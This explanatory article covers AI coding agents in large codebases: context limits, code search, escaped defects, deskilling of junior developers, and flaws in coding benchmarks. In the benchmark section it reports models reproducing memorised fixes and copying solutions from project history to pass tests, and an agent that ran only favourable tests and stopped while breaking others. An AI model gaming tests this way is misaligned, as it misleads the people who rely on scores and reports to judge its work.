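# AI-assisted software: the limits of models in large codebases, the loss of junior developers' skills, and the evidence on defects

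## The concern, and how a code change is written, checked and released

In AI-assisted software development, an AI model writes some or all of a program's code, while people decide what the program should do and check the result. The models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and produce either on request. Programmers first used them to finish a line of code or write a short snippet. Coding agents came into wide use in the first half of 2025. An agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little human input. By late 2026, agents were writing a large part of the world's new software.

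AI-assisted programming depends on people noticing models' mistakes, and critics doubt that they will. In large, old programs, models may make mistakes that automatic checks miss. Junior developers may never learn to spot these mistakes, because models now do the work that used to teach them how. Judging this concern takes some knowledge of how a code change is written, checked and released.

### One change, from request to users

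Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and a customer complains that the export button does nothing. The company's codebase (all the system's source code, tests, configuration and history) has a million lines, and no employee has read all of it.

Someone first turns the complaint into a task. *When AI builds itself*, an account by the AI company Anthropic of how it uses its own model, Claude, describes how engineers' tasks usually change with experience. New engineers get a fault that someone else has already specified, such as a broken export button. More experienced engineers get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior engineers decide which problems are worth working on.

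So a junior developer would probably write this change. After an hour of searching, the developer finds that some invoices are drafts with no date, and that a shared function for formatting dates crashes when the date is missing. The developer changes the function to return an empty piece of text instead, and the export button works again.

Tests are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. The author adds a test for exporting an undated invoice. The company's servers then run it along with the thousands of existing tests, and all of them pass.

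The author then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with an explanation attached. In review, another developer reads it, asks questions, and either approves it or sends it back. Senior developers do much of this reviewing, and their comments are a large part of how juniors learn the codebase. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase and decides what goes into it, accepts the change into the main version of the code, a step called the merge. Finally, the company releases the new version to production, the live system that customers use, where senior developers usually respond when something breaks. Developers call the whole process the software development life cycle, which Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes as running from planning through coding and testing to release.

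That night a different part of the program looks for overdue invoices. It uses the same date function. An empty text sorts before every real date, so the program takes each draft for an invoice long past due and emails the customer a demand for payment. The change contained a defect, a fault in code that makes the software behave wrongly under some condition. This one is also a regression, since it broke something that had worked. And because it passed tests and review and reached users, it is an escaped defect. (Had it given an attacker a way in, it would also be a vulnerability.)

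Nobody had written a test for reminders on undated invoices, so no test failed. The three changed lines looked sensible to the reviewer. To catch the fault, someone had to remember that the reminder job existed and how it compared dates. People tend to learn such details by breaking the code themselves.

### How far AI had taken over by late 2026

Nobody has measured the share of all new code that AI writes, and the available figures count different things. The highest come from companies that build the models. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers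 still have to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Developers in general report lower figures. DX, a firm that tracks how companies use AI, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the average for the first quarter of 2026 was roughly 30%. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professionals surveyed from May to July estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The parts add up to more than 100% because people picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Answers varied widely. About 22% got more than four-fifths of their code from agents, while programmers working mainly in C and C++, which are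 common in operating systems and machine controllers, still wrote 38% by hand. These self-reports are rough, but it seems fair to estimate that AI wrote between a third and a half of the average professional's code in the first half of 2026.

The use of agents has risen steeply since then. They drafted 17% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures count proposed changes and don't measure the quality of the code. For an earlier baseline, *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted them when the tools were only months old.

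Developers use AI much more to write code than to release it. Among those who use AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

Code review is under strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. It found that agents made coding more productive, but reviews then took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so part of the gain never reached finished software. Engineering leaders also report spending more time managing and fixing AI output than developers do, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). One response is to have AI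 do the reviewing too. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so its picture of overwhelmed human reviewers calls for some caution.

In the JetBrains data, senior developers delegate more of their coding to AI than juniors do, which doesn't fit the usual picture of juniors relying on AI while veterans resist it. About a quarter of senior developers generate over 80% of their code with agents, a larger share than among juniors, who more often write code themselves with AI assistance.

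### The concern as four claims

Taken apart, the concern consists of four claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each:

1. Models make errors in large codebases that tests miss.
2. Catching those errors takes expertise.
3. Developers form that expertise by doing work they now hand to models.
4. The errors that escape can do serious harm.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. If models stopped breaking the reminder job, it would matter much less to customers that nobody at the company remembered how the job works. If a second model could find the fault as reliably as an engineer with ten years' experience, expertise would still be useful but no longer scarce. Juniors might learn just as well by questioning an agent's code as by writing their own. Many defects that escape testing and review are also minor, such as a misaligned column.

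Some early figures illustrate each claim but don't settle it. On models and large codebases, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by DesignVerse, a vendor, that unmanaged agents working on older systems used the firm's own code less than 60% of the time. If an agent misses an existing date function and writes a second one, the company has to keep the two consistent. On expertise, 48% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. What people can easily verify depends on what they know, so a novice and a veteran who both gave this answer would have very different levels of protection against errors. Only 26% of respondents to Kerner's survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

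People who call AI-assisted software a safety problem may mean either of two things. The first is harm from faulty software, such as a false demand for payment, a leaked medical record or a pump that delivers the wrong dose. Engineers have dealt with this kind of harm for decades, and it is the same whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. The second is the loss of people's ability to oversee what AI produces. This can happen without any accident. A codebase might run smoothly for years while fewer and fewer employees can tell whether the next change matches its description.

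In a conference talk, *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) calls the second problem the "supervision paradox": reliance on AI tools disrupts the growth of junior developers, and so threatens the supply of engineers able to oversee the tools. Anthropic expects that once AI-written code matches human code in quality, people will stop writing code entirely and only review it. If that happens, future reviewers will have to develop their judgement without writing code, and it isn't obvious how.

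### Deskilling, never-skilling and a shortage of juniors

Talk of developers "losing their skills" can refer to three different problems. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling occurs when a novice doesn't acquire a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling occurs when a trainee accepts an AI's error and remembers it as fact. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* traces the term "never-skilling" to a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article about medical trainees, which also names mis-skilling and concedes that direct evidence from medical training does not yet exist. For programmers, there is some evidence from a small experiment, in which mostly junior engineers with an AI assistant scored lower than those without one on a quiz about the code they had just written.

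A shortage of junior developers is a hiring problem. If companies hire fewer beginners, there will be fewer senior developers in ten years, even if every beginner learns very well.

The three problems require different evidence. To detect deskilling, a researcher has to test the same experienced people before and after a long period of using the tools. To detect never-skilling, a researcher has to compare novices who learned with AI to novices who learned without it, ideally years later. A shortage would be visible in employment records. Deskilling would weaken review now, and it may deserve more attention than it gets because seniors already hand over so much code. The other two would do most of their damage in the 2030s, when today's beginners ought to be the ones who remember the reminder job. The remedies also have little in common. Regular practice by hand might maintain a veteran's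 skills, but it doesn't help a graduate who was never hired.

### Counting the defects that escape

A simple formula connects the pieces:

**escaped defects = changes × defects per change × share missed**

*Changes* is the number of changes a team merges in a week, *defects per change* is the average number of defects an author leaves in each change before any checking, and *share missed* is the fraction of those defects that tests and review both miss. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

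| Invented case | Changes per week | Defects per change | Share missed | Escaped defects per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Agents write most of it | 120 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 10.2 |
| The same, with a much better model | 120 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3 |
| The same, with much better review | 120 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| The same, with both somewhat better | 120 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3 |

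In the second row, the team merges 20% more changes, each change carries 70% more defects, and the checks miss 50% of defects instead of 30%. These moderate increases multiply (1.2 × 1.7 × 1.67), so customers encounter 3.4 times as many defects. The last three rows show ways to undo this increase. A model that makes fewer mistakes can do it alone, and so can a better reviewer, human or machine. Smaller improvements are enough if both the model and the reviewer improve.

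Some evidence supports both kinds of improvement. Anthropic says that its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less over the past year, including on the hardest tasks. The company also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates in retrospect that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Catching a third of the escaped defects in the second row would reduce them from 10.2 to 6.8, still more than twice the original number.

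The volume of changes may matter most. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a useless line can contain a fault as easily as a useful one. If changes rose eightfold, the product of the other two terms would have to fall to an eighth of its earlier value to keep the number of escaped defects level.

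The three terms also affect one another. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests and no extra time will read each one less closely, so more changes can raise the share of defects missed. When the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the reminder job in review for the same reason it did while writing, and the defects that remain will be the ones it is worst at detecting. The formula also shows why Chen and Stratton's finding is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Reviewers who send back more changes may be getting worse code, which would increase escaped defects, or they may be catching more of what is wrong with it, which would reduce them.

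## Why a large codebase is hard for a model

The number of defects an agent leaves in a change depends partly on how much of the codebase it takes into account. It can read all of a small program, but in a large one it has to choose what to read, and it can choose badly or lose track of what it has read. Sometimes it also needs a fact that nobody wrote down.

### How much code fits

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can consider at once. In late 2026, leading models have windows of about 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 for input. The Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox, a third-party guide.

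The number of tokens in a line of code varies, but 10 is a reasonable assumption. A codebase of 2 million lines then contains 20 million tokens, and a window of 1 million holds 5% of it:

**2,000,000 lines × 10 tokens = 20,000,000 tokens; 1,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 5%**

The invoicing company's million lines would come to 10 million tokens, a tenth of which would fit in the model's context window. In practice, less would fit, because the window also has to hold the agent's instructions, the output of its commands and its earlier reasoning. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the whole conversation so far goes back to the model at every step.

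Context windows are growing. On Anthropic's paid plans, Opus 4.8 has a window of 500,000 tokens and Opus 5 has one of 1 million. The window would have to double between four and five more times to hold 2 million lines of code. But most changes don't need the whole codebase, and the hard part is knowing which lines they need. Fixing the export button safely required the export code, the date function and the reminder job, perhaps a few hundred lines in all.

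### How an agent looks for code

The software around a model, called its harness, gives the model tools, manages what goes into its context window and runs its steps. The simplest search tool is text search. The agent searches for a word such as "formatDate", gets a list of every line that contains it, opens some of the files, and follows the names it finds there to other files. Claude Code works this way, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026).

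Other harnesses first build an index of the codebase. An index can record exact words, which functions call which, or the approximate meaning of each passage. Indexing by meaning lets a search for "overdue invoices" find relevant code that contains neither word. Anthropic objects that engineers keep changing the code, so an index may return a function that the team renamed two weeks ago. Some indexes reduce this problem by reprocessing each file that changes.

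Text search works badly for common names. In an example from Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*, a search for "allocate" in part of Kubernetes, a large open-source system for running software across many servers, gives 47 matches. They include the function's definition, calls, tests and documentation. A search for references to the relevant function gives its definition and the 12 places that call it. Anthropic warns that Claude can pick the wrong function or other named item when it only matches text, and recommends connecting Claude to a language server, the program behind the "go to definition" button in code editors.

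Agents also find the right file more easily than the right part of it. In *CodeScout* (2026), GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, scored 58.9 out of 100 for locating the relevant files in a set of real bug reports and 31.2 for locating the functions. (The score penalises both wrong answers and omissions.)

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of search by running Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 91 tasks in the same harness with and without a search index, three times each way. The tasks came from public benchmarks of real changes to Go, Java and Python projects. With the index, at least one of the right files was among the first five the agent reached in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 44.3% without it. The agent solved 50.4% of the tasks with the index and 41.9% without it.

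So the agent found a file that needed changing nearly twice as often, but solved only a fifth more tasks. One reason is that, even with the index, its first five files included on average only 61% of those that needed changing. On tasks that involved three or more files, it reached one of them early in 91.3% of attempts but solved the task in 42.0%.

The researchers work for SuperAGI, which makes both the harness and the index. The third arm of their experiment used the same model with OpenCode, a rival harness that uses only text search. OpenCode reached a right file early in 75.3% of attempts and solved 45.3% of the tasks. The difference in tasks solved between OpenCode and the indexed harness wasn't statistically significant. Much of the index's benefit may therefore have come from compensating for the SuperAGI harness's poor text search.

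Agents can also succeed without finding exactly the right lines. On *ContextBench*, which compares what agents read with code that people verified as relevant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.0% of tasks with an overlap score of 0.344 out of 1.

### Does code search help more in larger codebases?

The most direct evidence comes from Jarmak (2026), in *CodeScaleBench*, a benchmark of 370 tasks on more than 40 open-source projects. Jarmak works for Sourcegraph, which sells code-search tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did each task in Claude Code under two conditions. In one it had all the code on its own machine and ordinary tools such as text search. In the other it had no local code and had to use Sourcegraph's 13 tools. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and Sourcegraph's tools raised the average by just 0.035. Jarmak also broke the results down by size:

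| Lines of code | Tasks | Score with ordinary tools | Score with Sourcegraph's tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 400,000 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.770 | −0.080 |
| 400,000 to 2 million | 8 | 0.140 | 0.399 | +0.259 |
| 2 to 8 million | 48 | 0.521 | 0.483 | −0.037 |
| 8 to 40 million | 166 | 0.489 | 0.544 | +0.055 |
| Over 40 million | 145 | 0.462 | 0.492 | +0.030 |

Sourcegraph's later post, which draws on 1,281 runs of the benchmark, gives only the first two rows of differences. It concludes that agents with ordinary tools start to struggle systematically above roughly 400,000 lines. The full table doesn't support that threshold. The large gain between 400,000 and 2 million lines was measured on eight tasks, and the agent with ordinary tools did unusually badly on them. Across the 359 tasks on larger codebases, the average gain was about 0.03. Jarmak also found that the search tools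 made tasks about 13% more expensive, but the later post reports that they made them 30% cheaper.

On one Kubernetes task, an agent with ordinary tools followed references from file to file for 6,000 seconds and produced nothing. With Sourcegraph's search tools, it finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90. On a task to reorganise a finance library, the agent with ordinary tools changed only two of the seven affected files and scored 0.32, compared with 0.80 when it had the search tools. Sourcegraph chose these cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But the finance library task shows how a defect might escape review, because both edits were correct and a reviewer who saw only those two files would have had little reason to object.

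Sourcegraph argues that smarter models won't fix this, because every file leads to several more for any model that explores this way. It supports the argument with a comparison on nine tasks, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had Sourcegraph's search tools and Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, had the full code without them. Sonnet scored 0.698 and Fable 0.568, but two tasks account for more than four-fifths of the gap. The comparison suggests that a strong model can still miss code in other repositories (separately stored projects). It can't show how much a strong model gains from better search, because Sourcegraph didn't run Fable with the search tools.

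### When the window fills up

When an agent reads more code to avoid missing something, its context window fills with search results, abandoned attempts and irrelevant files, and the passage that matters becomes a smaller part of the input. Sourcegraph cites research in which models made poor use of information in the middle of long inputs. Sourcegraph also found that some agents with search tools took longer than those without, apparently because they found more code to read. Anthropic advises against loading too much into every session.

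It isn't clear how much this still matters for current models working on real code. Google Cloud's *Long context* reports that Gemini can find a particular piece of information in a window of 1 million tokens with over 99% accuracy. A model could do that almost perfectly and still fail in the invoicing example, where it would have to notice that an empty date in one file conflicts with a comparison in another, without being told to look for either.

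*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on codebases of different sizes and found almost no decline in comprehension as size increased. The study ran six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through 8,000 scenarios ranging from 10,000 to 1 million tokens. Average comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every size, and some models did slightly better on the largest projects.

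This result has several limitations. The projects are artificial, and half of them have fewer than about 5,800 lines. In most runs the agent started with a list of files and searched from there, so a large project didn't necessarily fill its context window. The comprehension score is a formula that rewards things like using a variety of tools and following the project's naming style, and it doesn't measure whether the finished program works. At most, the result suggests that agents that read selectively don't get worse just because the project is bigger.

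A better test would keep the task the same and enlarge only its surroundings. *LOCA-bench* (2026) uses this design to test agents in general. A version with real codebases and current models would be much more useful here than another retrieval score.

### What a summary leaves out

A long session can generate more text than the window holds, so harnesses shorten the record. Qiu and colleagues describe a typical scheme, modelled on the coding tool Cursor. When the window is 40% full, the harness starts reducing files that the agent hasn't opened in the last five turns to outlines, which keep function names but drop the code inside the functions. At 60%, the model summarises the older conversation, and the harness keeps only the first two turns and the last three word for word. At 95%, it keeps the last two turns and the current state of the project.

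Suppose an agent reads the reminder job's code early on while fixing the export button. Twenty turns later, the outline of that file still lists a function such as "findOverdueInvoices", but it no longer includes the date comparison that makes an empty date dangerous. The agent can reopen the full file at any time, but it must first identify the need to.

All six models scored low on the benchmark's measure of memory across a session, between 0.32 and 0.37. Models with windows of 128,000 tokens did better than those with 1 million. Qiu and colleagues blame the design of the models. But every model ran under the same compression scheme, so the harness could equally be responsible. (The measure combines consistent references to earlier names with staying on topic, so 0.32 doesn't mean that the agents remembered a third of what they had read.)

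Harness developers address this in two main ways. One is to use subagents, separate copies of the model with their own context windows. Anthropic describes teams that send a subagent to map part of the codebase and write its findings to a file before the main agent makes the edits. This keeps everything the subagent read and rejected out of the main agent's window. But the findings are also a summary, so they may omit the same crucial line.

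The other approach is to let the agent keep notes outside the context window. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. In Anthropic's test on the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A card game is weak evidence about codebases, but the result suggests that newer models benefit more from saved notes.

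### How small errors add up

A change to a large codebase may take an agent a hundred steps. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p* to the power *n*. For a hundred steps, that chance is about 37% when *p* is 99% and about 90% when *p* is 99.9%.

Real agents do better than this because they run tests and correct many of their own mistakes. Errors that go undetected still accumulate, so the quality of the tests matters more as tasks get longer.

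In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code on chains of refactoring tasks, with each chain carried out on the same codebase. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does. The model completed 77.9% of the individual tasks but only 29.4% of the whole chains. If each chain had five tasks and failures were independent, the completion rate for whole chains would be almost the same (0.779⁵ = 0.29).

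StateHarness is meant to help. It has the agent record its current hypothesis, decisions and unfinished work, searches for callers, tests and documentation that a change may affect, and reminds the agent of them later. Completed chains rose to 35.3%, but the improvement may be a single chain, since the two percentages match 5 and 6 chains out of 17. The pass rate on checks of follow-up work, such as updating documentation and references to moved code, rose more clearly, from 87.0% to 95.4%.

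The results were less reassuring on 37 chains of related bugs. StateHarness, which keeps track of a project for the agent, raised the share of bugs fixed from 35.1% to 39.5%, but regressions also rose, from 16 to 23.

One of these bugs closely resembles the invoicing example. It was in sqlglot, a library that translates between dialects of the database language SQL. The library rejected certain words in the Snowflake dialect. Plain Claude Code identified the cause, changed parsing code that several dialects share, ran the Snowflake tests, saw them pass and stopped. The change had broken ten existing tests that it hadn't run. With StateHarness, the agent made a similar change at first, but then reran the tests covering the files it had modified. A test for another dialect failed, so it withdrew the change and wrote a narrower one that broke nothing.

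Another common suggestion is to give agents more time and computation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Zou and colleagues also tested LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. On the chains of bugs, it took 37 minutes on average, compared with five for plain Claude Code, and used about eight times as many recorded tokens. It fixed fewer bugs than plain Claude Code (32.5%) and caused 47 regressions. On a separate set of five long tasks, it scored 0.525, compared with 0.427 for plain Claude Code. Extra computation seems to help when it is used for the right checks, and rerunning existing tests is a sensible first check because it needs little computation.

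Building a whole system also gets harder with size, because more parts have to fit together. *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on rebuilding 522 Python packages from their public interfaces and tests. A score of 1 means passing every test the original passes. The best model, GPT-5.6-terra, scored 0.525 on the easiest fifth or so of the packages and 0.129 on the hardest. The average score across all 13 models fell by a factor of ten. Difficulty depended mostly on the number of modules. The models wrote these packages from scratch, whereas an agent changing an existing system can rely on code that already works.

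### What isn't in the code

Better search and a larger context window help only if the information exists somewhere the agent can read. Suppose the invoicing company runs payments as a separate service with its own codebase. When a customer pays, the payments service sends a message to the invoicing service and waits two seconds for a reply. If none arrives, it sends the message again.

An agent has to create a PDF receipt for every payment. It adds the code to the function in the invoicing service that records payments. Within that file, the change is correct, because the function records the payment, creates the receipt and then sends its reply. The tests pass because they call the function directly and set no time limit.

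For a long invoice, however, creating the PDF takes three seconds. The payments service times out after two and sends the message again, so the invoicing service records a second payment that the customer never made.

The two-second limit is in a settings file in the other codebase. A search for the function's name wouldn't find it, because the payments service contacts a network address and its code doesn't contain that name. The company's senior engineers may follow a rule that a service should reply first and do slow work afterwards. If they learned it from an outage years ago and never wrote it down, a model can't find it by reading.

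A model can read what the code does, but often can't tell from it why developers rejected the alternatives. Code that looks redundant may be there because one large customer depends on it, or because a simpler version failed. An agent that tidies it up may reintroduce the original problem.

Developers can give the agent some of this knowledge. Access to both codebases would at least let it find the time limit. Jarmak found some of the largest gains from Sourcegraph's tools in investigating incidents and tracing vulnerabilities (+0.11 each), tasks that often span several repositories. Anthropic describes companies that connect Claude to their internal documentation and records of past tasks. It also recommends project notes, which Claude Code loads at the start of each session. The top-level note should contain only pointers and the most important warnings, and notes in each folder should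 give local rules. A script can propose additions to the notes when a session ends.

Anthropic suggests reviewing notes written for a model every three to six months, partly because advice meant for an old model can hold back a new one. A rule to change one file at a time might have kept an earlier model on track, but it would stop a later one from making a coordinated change across several files.

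It is hard to say how many agent failures come from missing knowledge of this kind. Benchmarks measure this poorly because a fair, automatically checked task has to state its requirements or let the agent discover them. Scores on such tasks probably understate the problem for companies whose rules are mostly unwritten.

### Model, harness or newcomer

The model's limits include the size of its context window and failures to connect two facts that are both in it. The harness determines which search tools the agent has, what stays in the window, and when a summary replaces the original. The choice of which tests to run depends on both the model and the harness. Claude could have run the other sqlglot tests without help, but it did so only when a change to the harness made it.

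Users often can't tell whether a problem comes from the model or the harness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks from a standard set of real bugs. Later releases showed no statistically significant increase in tasks solved, but used nearly twice as many tokens. Changes to the parts that manage context and communicate with the model were among those most often associated with a decline. Every specific change to which the researchers traced a decline had passed the project's automatic checks. People who complained about such declines generally blamed the model.

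A human newcomer shares several of these limits. No new employee can read 2 million lines, and most will at some point edit the wrong function or break a rule that nobody mentioned. The agent has some advantages, such as needing only seconds to read all 12 places that call a function. The newcomer can ask a colleague whether anything depends on a quick reply, and may sense from the colleague's reaction that something does. An agent can also ask, if its harness allows it and someone is there to answer.

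The larger difference between an employee and an agent is what they retain over time. An employee who causes the double payments will probably remember them for years. An agent starts its next session with only what a person or script has saved for it. A company that has been running for a decade may have thousands of such lessons, and loading them all into every session would leave too little room for the code. The agent then has to search the notes as well, and it may miss the one about slow replies just as it could miss a file.

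## How models score on large and growing codebases

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic way to grade the answers. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and much of what outsiders know about models' coding ability comes from these scores. In the second half of 2026, the best scores range from about 97% on one well-known benchmark to 16% on another. Much of this difference comes from what each benchmark counts as a success.

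### How tests grade a patch

Many coding benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model gets the original bug report and the code from before the repair, and produces a patch, or set of edits. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passed before the change and must still pass, which catches regressions. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

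A benchmark that grades changes by running a project's own tests detects only the regressions those tests detect, so a model can score high and still make the kind of error that worries critics. The invoicing company's faulty change to its date function would have received full marks, because it passed every test the company had.

Tests can also reject good work. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, with three engineers on each task. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability. Vals AI, a firm that tests models, sorts these tasks by how long a person would need. It puts 455 of the 500 at less than an hour and only three at more than four hours.

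### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its older model o3 couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

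The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import the function "get_annotation". That name comes from the original fix and isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in sympy, a mathematics library, but the task description mentioned only one of them.

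The models' training data also included some of the answers, because the projects are public and companies train models on public code. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt other models about the tasks, GPT-5.2, given a fragment of the bug report, reproduced the fix to a login function in the web framework Django. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another project's code word for word.

The audit makes later scores hard to interpret. OpenAI considered the faulty tasks, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to pass even for the most capable model or human. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. But Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 solved between 90% and 100% of the tasks in each difficulty group, which works out to about 97% overall, so it must have passed most of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the original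 repairs or become good at predicting what hidden tests require, but neither would help it much in a company's private codebase. Several other models from 2026 score almost as high, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, after a similar audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

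Many of these faults make models look worse than they are, but some make them look better. Engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks was tests that checked too little, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. An incomplete fix can pass such tests, and this is the sort of defect that also escapes detection in real projects.

An overall score also doesn't show which tasks a model solves. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Agents tended to succeed when the correct change was confined to a small part of the project and touched less central code. Code is less central when fewer other parts depend on it, developers change it less often and it has fewer branches. A shared date function, for example, is central. The pattern is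 a correlation, and the strongest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Still, a company that mostly changes shared components shouldn't expect the average score to apply to its work.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published a direct comparison between test results and human judgement. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. METR paid them to review patches on GitHub as they would any pull request.

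The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether valid patches were failing the tests. This rarely happened, as the maintainers found a valid patch among the 31 for only one of the 27 tasks involved.

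The maintainers, who weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch, also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. Much of the disagreement seems to be a matter of taste, because they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches were accepted for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

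On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for how strict they were with patches written by people. The gap appeared in all three projects.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke other code. The rest worked but were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The patches with bugs or breakages matter most because they had passed both sets of tests. Experts found the faults by reading short changes they couldn't run. That supports two claims behind the concern, that models make errors tests miss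 and that catching them takes expertise. Some of these rejections may have been mistaken, since the same reviewers also rejected a third of the human patches.

The kind of failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. The main change with Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models. METR also found signs that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was growing by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate was uncertain. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with an error far larger than the estimate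 itself.

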